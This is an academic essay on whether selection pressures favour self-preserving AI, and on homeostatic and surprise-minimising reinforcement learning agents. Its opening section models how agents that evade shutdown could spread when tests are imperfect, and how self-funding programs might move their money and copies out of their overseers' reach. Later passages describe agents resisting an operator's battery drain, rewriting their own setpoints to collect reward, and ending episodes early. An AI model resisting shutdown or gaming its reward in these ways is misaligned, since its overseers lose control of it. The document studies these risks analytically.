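Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that something like evolution will shape commercial and military AI. He starts from biologists' three conditions for natural selection: there must be variation, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI development appears to meet all three, since many developers build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do not sell. He also assumes that selfish traits help a system spread. A system that deceives people, gains influence or is hard to switch off may persist where a more accommodating one disappears. He argues that competition will push companies and armies to hand work over to AI systems and supervise them less, even if nobody involved wants the result.

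The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can satisfy the minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that selection becomes less like wild evolution when intelligent agents direct it with foresight. People who choose which AI systems to keep are then more like dog breeders, and they can select for obedience and lack of aggression. Even a ruthless market might reward those qualities if customers want them. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if AI systems went *feral*, reproducing without human supervision.

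They seem right about the first step. Variation, inheritance and unequal success do not by themselves favour any particular trait. In Tierra, changing how the system shared out processor time was enough to determine whether short programs had the advantage. Tierran programs also made their own copies, whereas a company decides whether to make more copies of a commercial model. The company should normally be less willing to copy a model that visibly resists being switched off.

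Breeders can select only for what they can observe. Centuries of weeding rice fields by hand produced barnyard grass that looks like rice. Similarly, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) reports evolved programs that behaved differently when they were being tested. A population can also carry bad goals if good habits shield those goals from both human notice and selection pressure. And if a system preserves itself as a means to finishing its work, a buyer who selects for finished work could get self-preservation too.

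How fast evasive agents spread depends heavily on how their owners choose which agents to copy. Suppose a thousand AI agents are running and one of them evades closure. Each month the owners close a tenth of the others and replace them with copies of agents picked at random from those still running. The ratio of evasive agents to others grows by a factor of 1/0.9 a month, so evasive agents make up half the total after about 66 months. Suppose instead that the owners copy only agents that pass a test for evasiveness. If the test always detects it, the number of evasive agents stays at one. If the test misses half of the evasive agents, they still reach half the total, but it takes about ten years.

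None of these agents needs to want to survive, and the owners direct all the copying. So Hendrycks's conclusion can hold without any agent going feral, provided that evasive agents escape closure and the tests are imperfect. Boudry and Friederich's conclusion holds if the tests are good, or if the owners can close evasive agents some other way. The calculation leaves out what Hendrycks most fears, that competition will make owners skip the tests because testing is slow and their rivals don't do it. It also leaves out the chance that customers would notice an evasive agent and stop paying for it.

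Customers may not provide much protection, because people who hire an agent have good reason to want it to obey them but less reason to care how it treats others. A dog bred to guard a house can be perfectly obedient to its owner and still bite visitors.

The balance would change again if agents had to pay their own running costs. A program might rent its server with money it earns, stop when the money runs out, and buy more servers for altered copies of itself. Its bank balance would be its energy store. Customers would still influence which programs survived, but they would be choosing a service and might never learn whether the program behind it would accept being shut down. Copies could start without an owner's approval. Anyone able to freeze the account or shut down the server would still have control over the program, but a variant that moved its money and copies out of that person's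 reach would be the most likely to survive.

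## Agents rewarded for keeping a body in balance

Ackley and Littman let evolution decide what their agents would judge good. A designer can instead write a formula that calculates reward directly from the condition of a body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) gave such a formula in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, and researchers have since used it to train simulated animals and robots.

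Keramati and Gutkin combined homeostasis with reinforcement learning to explain animal behaviour. Their model computes the value of food from the state of the body.

### From a body to a reward

The internal state H is a list of numbers (h₁, h₂, …), one for each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature. The setpoint H* lists the target values in the same order. The drive takes each deviation from the setpoint, raises it to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root:

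D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

An action has an outcome K, which lists what it adds to each quantity, so the body moves from H to H + K. The reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With m = n = 2 the drive is ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida and colleagues state in their 2025 review. (Keramati and Gutkin say this of m = n = 1, but those values give the sum of the absolute deviations. The two measures agree only when the body has a single need.)

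Suppose the creature on the grid now needs water as well as food, with setpoints of 10 for both, and its energy is 6 and its water 9. The deviations are 4 and 1, so the drive is √17, or about 4.12. Three units of food would raise its energy to 9 and cut the drive to √2, about 1.41, for a reward of about 2.71. Three units of water would raise its water to 12, which is 2 above the setpoint, and increase the drive to √20, about 4.47, for a reward of about −0.35. A single unit of water would earn about 0.12.

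Water can therefore be a reward or a punishment, depending on the dose and the state of the drinker. A learner such as the Q-learning creature can handle this if its state includes the internal readings, because it then keeps separate estimates for drinking when thirsty and drinking when full. Learned estimates also help with a problem in Hull's theory, which had trouble explaining why money, or a light that comes on before food, can be rewarding without reducing any drive. In the case of the light, the estimate of future reward spreads back to it from the meal.

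### Why collecting reward keeps the body steady

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an agent collecting as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoint. The proof takes a few lines. Let D₀ be the starting drive and D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on the drives after each step. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ has a weight of −1 in the first bracket and +γ in the second, which leaves −(1 − γ). D₂ has −γ and +γ², which leaves −(1 − γ)γ. Collecting the terms gives

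total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so the agent can get more reward only by reducing the bracketed term, the discounted sum of the later drives.

The published proof compares routes that end at the setpoint, where the final drive is zero. The same algebra works for an agent that never dies, provided its drive stays bounded, because the leftover term shrinks to zero. It does not work if the agent dies away from the setpoint. In that case, how the designer scores the death matters a great deal.

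Two routes from a drive of 4 down to 0 show the effect of discounting. The first goes through 2, 0 and 0, while the second goes through 8, 2 and 0, so the creature gets much hungrier before it recovers. With γ = 0.9, the first route earns 3.8 and the second about 3.02. Without discounting, both earn exactly 4, because the reward for a later fall in drive cancels the penalty for any rise. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with a walker who wants to stay as low as possible during an hour's hill walk. If each step down earns as much as a step up loses, the walker's total depends only on the start and the finish, unless early steps count for more.

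They conclude that an animal must discount the future to keep its body stable, and offer this as a reason why animals do. The conclusion depends on defining reward as a *fall* in drive. An agent penalized at every step by the amount of its present drive would receive a total penalty of 2 on the first route and 10 on the second, so it would prefer the first even without discounting.

When reward is defined as a fall in drive, an agent can't gain reward overall by making itself hungry and then eating. If its drive rises from 0 to 4 and returns to 0, it receives −4 and then 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, a net loss of 0.4. Some earlier models multiplied the size of a meal by the eater's deprivation but did not penalize becoming deprived, so an agent could do well by starving itself before each meal.

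### Warming up before the alcohol arrives

Hull's theory could not explain why animals prepare for a need that they don't yet have. Keramati and Gutkin tested their own theory on an example of this from a rat experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. Each day the experimenters gave the rats a distinctive cue, injected them with alcohol, and took their temperature every 30 minutes for the next two hours. On the first day the temperature fell significantly, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves when they noticed the cue.

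In the simulation, an agent observes the cue and chooses between a warming response and doing nothing. It receives alcohol an hour later either way, and its temperature is then measured four times at half-hour intervals. The value of each choice is the discounted sum of the falls in drive over the next 24 hours. Warming first takes the body above its setpoint, which increases its drive, but then cancels part of the cooling, so the total deviation is smaller than if the agent had done nothing. Averaged over 500 simulated agents, the warming response became more common over successive trials and the dip in temperature shrank. When Keramati and Gutkin withheld the alcohol, the agents still warmed themselves and overshot the setpoint, as the rats had.

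Keramati and Gutkin gave the agents a warming response of about the right size and timing, so the agents only had to learn when to use it. In the rival theory of predictive homeostasis, or allostasis, preparations of this kind are reflexes, such as shivering at a signal of cold. Keramati and Gutkin make a stronger claim, which the simulation doesn't test. They predict that an animal could also learn an arbitrary action for the purpose, such as pressing a lever to get warmth.

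A person injects the alcohol, and the agent learns to cancel its effect. Ashby's homeostat could have done this only after a needle had gone out of range, but an agent that learns from falls in drive can act at the first reliable warning. If an operator always sounded a tone before draining a robot's battery, the same kind of learning would favour charging at the tone. This would be built-in self-preservation directed against a person, although nobody had rewarded the robot for resisting anyone. The simulated agents could not show stronger resistance because they could not prevent the injection.

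### What the exponents do

The values of m and n determine how appetite depends on need. Keramati and Gutkin recommend n greater than m, and m greater than 1. The reward for one unit of food shows why:

| Energy below setpoint by | Water below setpoint by | n = 4, m = 2 | n = 2, m = 2 | n = 2, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.27 | 0.66 | 7 |

With a single need, the drive is the deviation raised to the power n/m. If n equals m, the drive grows linearly and a unit of food is worth the same at any level of hunger, as the first two rows of the middle column show. If n is greater than m, the drive gets steeper as the creature gets hungrier. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deviation. A unit of food then lowers the drive from 16 to 9 when the creature is 4 units short, but only from 1 to 0 when it is 1 unit short.

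The condition that m is greater than 1 matters when there are several needs. In the last row, thirst makes the food worth less, because the root flattens out as the sum inside it grows. With m = 1 there is no root to take, and thirst has no effect on the immediate reward for food. Animals do show this kind of interference. Rats short of calcium, for instance, lose some of their appetite for phosphorus. (The inequality that Keramati and Gutkin print for this effect has the wrong sign, but their text describes it correctly, and the 2025 review prints it the right way round.)

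A drive that steepens as the deficit grows also makes an agent cautious. For the creature that is 4 short of energy and not thirsty, with n = 4 and m = 2, a guaranteed 2 units of food reduces the drive from 16 to 4, a reward of 12. A coin toss between 4 units and none gives a reward of either 16 or 0, which averages 8. In a simulation, the agent came to prefer a compartment that supplied energy steadily over one that supplied the same average amount erratically.

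Caution of this sort helps only if the agent learns it before it gets into danger. The drive provides feedback long before death, which Ackley had called the worst possible teacher. Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its setpoint, with no prior knowledge, and let it move its internal state up or down by one unit at a time. The agent wandered at random at first, so it was unlikely to take many steps in the same direction before turning back. Each time it turned back, it had already learned that stepping outwards from that point brought a loss. In a million trials it never went more than 40 units from the setpoint.

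The simulation did not include death. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61, so at least one agent would have died if a deviation of 50 had been fatal. The method also depends on small steps, since an agent that could move 50 units in one step would get no warning.

### Misjudging a meal

So far the agent has known exactly what each meal adds to its body. A real animal learns from a meal well before fully digesting it, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the animal estimates the meal's effect from taste and smell. They write this estimate as K̂ and compute the reward as D(H) − D(H + K̂), while the body itself changes by the true effect, K.

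They support this with an experiment by McFarland, in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then made the green key useless and introduced a yellow one. Animals that received water in the mouth from the yellow key soon switched to it, and stopped once they had drunk enough. Animals that received the same amount directly into the stomach never switched to it, even though water by either route was equally effective at making them stop drinking. In the model, agents learn from the estimate but stop drinking based on the true amount, and simulated agents reproduced both patterns.

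The proof that reward brings stability holds only if the estimates are right on average. Saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories, would fool such an agent. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) describes a more worrying case. Rats that are short of sodium will drink salty water they normally avoid, and without previous experience they can't tell sodium chloride from lithium chloride, which does not make up the shortage. Duriez and colleagues fitted simulated agents to the rats' choices and gave the two salts the same initial estimate. A sodium-starved agent offered sodium and potassium learned to choose sodium, but one offered sodium and lithium went on choosing each with a probability of around 0.4.

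Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus T to the reward for especially tasty food, regardless of need. Their simulated agent started 50 units below its setpoint. On ordinary food it climbed to the setpoint and stayed there, but on tasty food with the same nutritional content it settled above the setpoint and ate more in total. When the drive is the squared deviation from the setpoint, the bonus is exactly equivalent to raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the amount each bite adds. If the setpoint is 10, each bite adds 1 unit and T is 4, the agent will behave as though its setpoint were 12.

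The same algebra describes an agent that gets no bonus but underestimates its energy by 2 units. A person watching the agent eat could not tell whether it had a raised setpoint, a gauge that read low, or an extra reward for eating. If an engineer adds points for useful work to a homeostatic reward, and that work also changes the body, the points can shift the level at which the body settles.

### Bodies that run down by themselves

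Researchers had put drives into learning robots before 2014. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) represented a robot's conflicting goals as a set of drives. Each drive ranged from 0 (complete dissatisfaction) to 1 (complete satisfaction) and produced its own reward signal. The priorities among the drives adapted during the robot's lifetime and gave extra weight to resources that were hard to reach. Keramati and Gutkin's formula has no separate priorities, because the shape of the drive already makes the largest shortage the most pressing.

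Their original theory left something out, however. A body in it stays put when the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach its setpoint once and never act again. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, gave the agent a body that changes all the time, whether or not it acts. They also replaced separate steps with continuous time, in which the reward at any moment is the rate at which the drive is falling. The main result survives in almost the same form:

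total reward = present drive + ln(γ) × (discounted total of future drive)

The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so more reward again means less deviation.

Their agent is given its drive function but has to learn how its body and surroundings work. It learns with two neural networks, one that predicts how each action will change its body and surroundings and one that estimates the total future deviation from any given state. The agent usually picks the action with the lowest predicted deviation, but occasionally picks at random to keep exploring. It moves around a closed room with resources at fixed places. Muscle fatigue first stops it from running and then, at a higher level, from walking. If it goes too long without sleep, it can only sleep.

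After training, Laurencon and colleagues mapped the second network's estimates across the room for an agent short of one resource at a time. The expected deviation was lowest near whichever resource the agent lacked, so the network had learned where to go for each need. This result is mostly qualitative, but *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) gives more numbers for a later version. The agent there needs two resources, with setpoints of 1 and 2, and starts with very little of either. While it explored, its stores fell below zero. From about 3,000 iterations onward, neither store fell below 1. By 8,000, the second was approaching its setpoint. In a run of 14,000 iterations, the agent's behaviour levelled off and it walked directly to whatever it needed.

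A real body cannot have a store below zero, and this agent got through its worst period only because nothing in the program could kill it. The study also did not compare the agent with one trained on a different reward, so it shows that an agent can learn to regulate itself this way, but not that the homeostatic reward works better than a simpler one.

### Four legs and two nutrients

In Japan, Naoto Yoshida (2018) trained agents on a single reward derived from a probabilistic model of survival. The agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilise their essential variables, in some environments from visual input. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021), Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared several definitions of reward and found that those using the difference in drive performed best. Laurencon and colleagues reported that a plain reward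 for catching food did not produce homeostasis, which makes sense because such a reward gives an agent no reason to stop eating.

Rewarding differences in drive probably works better because it gives the learner clearer feedback sooner. By the earlier formula, a reward for falls in drive has the same best policy as a penalty of (1 − γ) times the drive at each step. But with γ at 0.99, a meal that lowers the drive from 4 to 3 would change that penalty only from 0.04 to 0.03, while the reward for the fall would be a full point. Yoshida and colleagues connect this to *reward shaping*, which adds hints to a reward to speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

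*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest test so far of whether such agents eat as animals do. The animal, modelled in a physics simulator, has four legs and eight motorised joints, and it has to learn to walk as well as to eat. Twenty times a second, a neural network sets the force at each joint based on 27 numbers about posture and movement, 40 about the distance to food in different directions, and two about the body's stores of a red and a blue nutrient.

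Both setpoints are 0. Each store falls by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball of the matching colour raises it by 0.1, enough to last about 33 seconds. The animal dies of excess if either store goes above 1, and of hunger if either falls below −1. Without food, it would survive for about five and a half minutes from the setpoint. The reward is 100 times the fall in squared distance from the setpoint, minus small penalties for tilting and for using force. Because the drive is the squared distance, without a square root, a shortage of red has no effect on the immediate reward for blue. Training ran for up to 150 million steps, or about 87 days of simulated time.

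Yoshida and colleagues then borrowed a test from nutritional biology. An animal that can choose its food freely ends up eating a characteristic amount of each nutrient, its *intake target*. If experimenters give it only one food, with the nutrients in the wrong proportions, it has to eat too much of one, too little of the other, or both. Biologists have found three typical compromises, all of them known from locusts. Suppose the target is 10 units of each nutrient and the food contains three parts red to one part blue:

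| Compromise | Red eaten | Blue eaten | Simulated body that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 12 | 4 | The two stores run down separately |
| Equal distance | 15 | 5 | A surplus of one nutrient makes up a shortage of the other |
| No interaction | 30 | 10 | Only the blue store can leave its setpoint |

Under the first rule, an animal stops eating when its total intake is as near the target as the food allows. Under the second, it stops when its excess of red equals its deficit of blue. Under the third, it eats until it has enough blue, however much red comes with it. The simulated animals all had the same reward function and differed only in metabolism. In 20 runs of 8,000 steps for each food mixture, each kind of animal came close to its theoretical curve. The study did not include a learner with a different kind of reward, so the curves are the only standard of comparison.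 The averages cover only the runs in which the animal survived.

The fit was worst for the first kind of body on foods that were mostly red, where the animals ate too much. They probably misjudged the outcome of eating, as the rats did with the lithium. During training, blue balls contained only blue nutrient. In the test, every ball had the same mixture whatever its colour, but an animal short of blue kept collecting blue balls and took in a lot of red with each one. It could not learn that the balls had changed, because the experimenters had frozen its network before the test.

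An animal in the same position would probably change its habits. Insects can learn within hours to associate a smell or a colour with a nutrient they lack. Yoshida (2025) proposes giving a homeostatic agent a network with memory. The agent already observes its internal state and can work out from it how rewarding its recent actions were. A network that remembers these readings might therefore adjust to new conditions without further training. He tests the idea on a simple task in which the agent chooses among options whose effects on its body change over time.

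The 2025 review lists homeostatic agents that have been scaled up to learn from camera-like images, control many joints at once, and run on a physical robot. Exploration is harder for these agents than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent that has found water has to stay near it while still searching for food. To address this, Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own sub-agent and let the sub-agents compete over what to do next. The review reports that this made learning more efficient in complex environments.

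### Who chooses the setpoints

In their review, Yoshida and colleagues present homeostatic learning as a way for a machine to meet several needs without an external reward system. The machine does calculate its own reward, but someone still has to decide which quantities count as needs, where the setpoints are and how much each deviation matters. Keramati and Gutkin attribute these choices to evolution in animals, and Duriez and colleagues estimated a setpoint from what rats drank. For an artificial agent, the designer decides, so Jonas's old objection that a feedback device's goals come from outside it applies here too.

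The nutrition study shows how much the designer's choice can matter. In a further experiment, Yoshida and colleagues kept the body's two separate stores but raised the weight on deviations in blue relative to red from 1:1 to 16:1. As the ratio rose, the animals gave red less priority, and their eating moved from the closest-distance rule toward the no-interaction rule. On some food mixtures, so few animals survived 8,000 steps that the researchers left those results out.

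A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose an animal starts at its setpoints, has a food that is three parts red to one part blue, and eats the amount that makes its weighted drive lowest at the end of the test. With equal weights, it eats about 19 balls and finishes with red at 0.24 and blue at −0.72, away from its setpoints but safe. With a 16:1 weighting in favour of blue, it needs about 36 balls to minimise its drive, which would bring red to 1.54, well past the limit of 1. The weighting makes red count for less in the reward relative to blue but doesn't change how much red the body can tolerate, so an animal following its drive would die of excess about two-thirds of the way through the test.

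Letting the agent adjust its own setpoints might prevent such mistakes, but it could create other problems. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that setpoints which shift with experience could explain drug tolerance and addiction, and researchers have since built a model of cocaine addiction based on this idea. An artificial agent whose actions could change its setpoint might fail in a simpler way. At energy 6, the quickest way to remove its hunger would be to lower the target from 10 to 6. It would collect the full reward for a meal without eating, and it could repeat this each time its energy fell, until it starved.

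## Agents that survive by avoiding surprise

Keramati and Gutkin's agents need a setpoint for every quantity they regulate. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to describe survival with a single quantity, surprise. An animal can stay alive in only a small share of the states its body could be in, so an animal that lasts must spend nearly all its time in that share. Which states these are depends on the animal. For a whale, as *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* points out, being in the deep sea is probable and being on shore is improbable, while for a human it is the other way round. Friston's *free energy principle* treats staying alive as staying in states that are probable for one's kind, which amounts to keeping average surprise low. (The philosopher Kathryn Nave denies that this is an adequate account of life.)

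"Surprise" here doesn't refer to a feeling, and *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) uses the word "surprisal" to avoid the confusion. Suppose a model of a healthy human body gives temperature a bell curve centred on 37°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. If a thermometer reads to the nearest tenth of a degree, the model gives a reading of 37.0 a probability of about 0.08, which is a surprise of 2.5. For other readings,

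surprise ≈ 2.5 + 2 × (temperature − 37)²

A temperature of 38°C therefore has a surprise of 4.5. At 41°C the surprise is 34.5, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a quadrillion.

The squared term is effectively a drive. The centre of the curve is the setpoint, and the width determines how much a deviation matters. For example, halving the standard deviation would change the 2 to an 8. A probability model can also describe things that a single setpoint can't, such as an animal with one normal temperature in summer and another in hibernation.

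### Why the agent minimises free energy

An agent usually can't calculate its surprise. To find the probability of an observation, it would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways the world could have produced it, as *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* explains.

Suppose a robot has an overheating alarm. Its model gives a probability of 0.1 that the motor is hot. The alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the motor is hot and 0.1 if it isn't, so the total probability of an alarm is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, and the surprise is 1.77. The calculation is easy with two possible causes, but a robot with a camera would have to consider every arrangement of objects and lighting that could have produced its picture.

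The agent therefore works with a guess, q, which assigns a probability to each possible cause, and calculates its *free energy*:

F = Σ q(cause) × ln[q(cause) / p(cause and observation)]

Free energy equals the surprise plus a divergence, which measures how far the agent's guess is from the correct probabilities given the observation. A divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. By lowering its free energy, an agent therefore lowers the upper limit on its surprise.

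If the robot hears the alarm and still believes there is a 0.1 chance that the motor is hot, its free energy is 2.09. The correct probability is now 0.08/0.17, or 0.47. Once the robot adopts that figure, its free energy falls to 1.77, which is the surprise of hearing the alarm. Changing its estimate again can't lower its free energy further, so the robot has to act. If it cools the motor and the alarm stops, the surprise is 0.19, because silence has a probability of 0.83.

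### How active inference chooses an action

*Active inference* is the name for choosing actions in this way. An agent has to choose before it knows what it will observe, so it scores each plan by its *expected free energy* and takes the plan with the lowest score. One common form of the score has two parts:

expected free energy = distance from preferences + expected uncertainty

The preferences, usually called *prior preferences*, are probabilities that the designer assigns to observations as if they were predictions. To keep a creature fed, the designer gives it a model in which it nearly always observes that it is fed, and the creature then acts to make that prediction come true. The distance is the divergence between the observations a plan would probably bring and the preferred ones. The uncertainty is how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the true state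 of the world.

For example, suppose the creature on the grid has an energy gauge that reads "fed" or "hungry", and its preferences give these readings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In one part of the grid the gauge works perfectly, and in another it reads at random.

| Plan | Predicted chance of reading "fed" | Distance | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat where the gauge works | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
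| Eat where the gauge is random | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Rest where the gauge works | 0.2 | 1.36 | 0 | 1.36 |

The creature eats where the gauge shows the result, because eating where the gauge is random scores only slightly better than going hungry, even though the food is just as good.

The survival drive comes entirely from the preferences of 0.9 and 0.1. If the designer swaps them, eating where the gauge works scores 1.76 and resting scores 0.04, so the creature starves even though its algorithm hasn't changed. The preferences also differ from rewards because the creature tries to match them. Being certain of reading "fed" would therefore score 0.11, slightly worse than a nine in ten chance. A designer who wants the creature always fed would need to replace the 0.9 with a number much closer to 1.

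### The dark room

An agent that only avoids surprise should, it seems, find a dark, quiet room and stay there, but animals rarely do this. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) debates this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Thornton poses a dilemma for the theory that agents survive by avoiding surprise. If an agent bases its probabilities on how often it has received each sensation, the best place for it is the least stimulating one. If it can use any model, every behaviour is unsurprising under some model, and the theory is true by definition.

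Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. Sensations in a dark room vary very little, so their entropy, calculated without a model, is low. But if an agent's model gives darkness and silence a very low probability, its surprise stays high the whole time it is there, and it will leave. A dark room is unsurprising to animals that live in caves.

Thornton answers the dark-room problem by imagining robot cameras at a football match, each of which sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. One expects pictures to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects fine texture, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. A third expects roughly what people expect, so it recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. All of them are minimising surprise. Friston says that evolution, or a designer, would select the camera with the lowest average surprise in that environment.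 Clark doubts that this settles the matter, because someone still has to specify the cameras' job and the period over which to average. He accepts the reply to the dark-room problem, but says the question is now how creatures came to have their particular models.

Friston accepts part of the charge, comparing the tautology to the one in natural selection, where the fit survive and their survival shows they were fit. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) likewise describes the principle as "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which is no guide to throwing a ball but can be used to simulate its path.

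The psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They argue that hunger need not drive an agent out of the room, because hunger there is easy to predict. It gets worse until the agent dies. They also doubt Friston's reply that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will not stay in them, since a similar prediction could explain anything people do, including dancing and giving to charity. A hungry agent could also remove the mismatch between its prediction and its state by changing the prediction instead of eating, much as an agent that controlled its own setpoint could stop being hungry by lowering it.

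Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, answered that an agent minimising its errors over the long term will explore, and so leave the room. Others answered that agents are built to make optimistic predictions, such as that they will have a full stomach. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone objected that an optimistic prediction is just a prediction of what one wants, so this answer reintroduces desires under another name. They also imagined a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip and a thermostat meet every bodily need. A surprise minimiser whose only preferences concern its body should be happy there, but most people would want to leave.

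The formula for expected free energy suggests that Friston's reply relies mostly, but not entirely, on the agent's preferences. Suppose the designer gives every possible observation the same probability, so that the agent prefers nothing. The two parts of the score then combine to favour the plan from which the agent expects to learn most about the hidden state of the world. The agent leaves a familiar dark room, as Seth and colleagues say, because it has nothing to learn there. But without preferences it has no reason to eat or to look after itself in any other way, and it would starve if starving were more informative than the alternatives.

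This is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain why people want what they want, but less so for an engineer, who can write the preferences directly and prevent learning from changing them. If the engineer wanted a robot only to survive, settling in the Homeostatic Room would be a success.

### SMiRL: surprise relative to the agent's own past

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tried the other side of Thornton's dilemma. They note that methods based on active inference typically encode the reward for a task as a fixed prior. Their agents have no such prior. Each agent fits a model to the states it has visited so far in the current episode, and its reward at each step is the log-probability of the new state under that model:

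rₜ = log pₜ₋₁(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t and pₜ₋₁ is the model fitted to the earlier states. In Tetris, the model records how often each square of the board has contained a block. If a square has been empty nine times out of ten, finding it empty again gives a reward of −0.11, while finding it full gives −2.30. The agent's policy also receives the model's current parameters and the number of steps so far, so it can learn that an unfamiliar state may be worth entering if it makes later states more familiar.

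Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose environments that become disorderly if the agent does nothing useful.

| Task | The threat | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, on a small board | Blocks pile up to the top | To clear rows |
| Two scenarios from the game Doom | Enemies throw fireballs | To dodge them |
| Two-legged robot at a cliff | It starts out sliding towards the edge | To brace itself against the ground |
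| The same robot on a treadmill | The platform moves backwards | To jump forwards |
| The same robot on a pedestal | Random forces and flying boxes | To stay on top |

The experiments compared surprise-minimising agents with two kinds of novelty-seeking agent (ICM and RND) and with agents trained on the real reward for the task. In Tetris, the surprise minimiser eventually played almost perfectly, with no deaths, and matched an agent trained to avoid dying. The novelty seekers created increasingly varied patterns of blocks and got worse at the game. In the robot tasks, the novelty seekers jumped off the cliff and the pedestal because there are many different ways to fall.

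The surprise-minimising agent needed help with exploration. In a haunted house where enemies chase the agent, it found the safe room only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places. It then learned to accept more surprise while it searched for the doors in return for much less later. A novelty bonus also improved its gait on the treadmill. When Berseth and colleagues added the reward for avoiding surprise to an ordinary reward for walking, the robot learned faster and fell less.

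They also reintroduced preferences by filling the agent's memory with chosen Tetris boards before play began, which led it to build a box or a checkerboard pattern. An agent given such a false past treats conditions that someone else chose as its own normal state.

These results show that an agent that avoids surprise can protect itself skilfully without any reward for surviving, at least where disaster looks unusual. This may not hold in general, and Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do badly on most Atari games, where the screen stays fairly orderly by itself.

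### Back in the dark room

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) tested this limit in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They put a surprise minimiser in a maze where nothing moves except the agent, and it stood still, as Thornton's argument predicts. In another world, where butterflies fly about at random, the same kind of agent learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly can no longer cause surprises. A surprise maximiser reached the goal of the maze but avoided the butterflies.

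Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses, at the start of each episode, whether to minimise surprise or maximise it. It favours whichever choice moves the entropy of its experience further from that of an agent acting at random. It learned to maximise surprise in the maze and to minimise it in Tetris. On a large map it caught more than half of the butterflies. On a small one, where even random movement catches most of them, it learned to avoid them, because that changed the entropy more than catching them would. The rule therefore leads the agent towards what it can control, which isn't always what is good for it. In simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest, controlling entropy had little to do with playing well.

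Avoiding surprise has also had a more practical use. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes a simulated energy-pricing system that received a small reward for avoiding surprise, with a weight of about 0.12, on top of its usual reward. The added reward made energy use steadier than the usual reward alone did, but it was unrelated to the system's own survival.

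### Would such an agent mind being switched off?

None of these experiments included an off switch, so the answer has to be worked out from the formulas. It depends on whether the agent's model includes "off" as a state or the sum of surprises stops when the agent is switched off.

If the sum stops when the episode ends, the agent may get a higher total by ending it early. A probability is never greater than 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and another step of Tetris can never raise the total. Berseth and colleagues saw something like this in training. Their Doom agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting state, so the researchers turned on the game's "god mode" to prevent it. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked the pieces in one tower, which kept the board predictable but lost the game. The researchers changed the game so that a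 loss cleared the board but the episode continued. The "deaths" that the trained agents avoided were therefore not simulated deaths in the strict sense, because the agents went on to observe what came next.

When quantities are continuous, the choice of units can determine whether the agent benefits from a longer episode. The agent scores a state by the logarithm of its probability density, which is positive when the density is greater than 1. The temperature curve above has a peak density of about 0.8 per degree, with a logarithm of −0.2. If the designer records temperature in tens of degrees, the peak density is 8 and its logarithm is 2.1. Each healthy step then adds to the agent's score, so the agent has a reason to keep the episode going. In an episode of fixed length, the change of units would not affect its behaviour.

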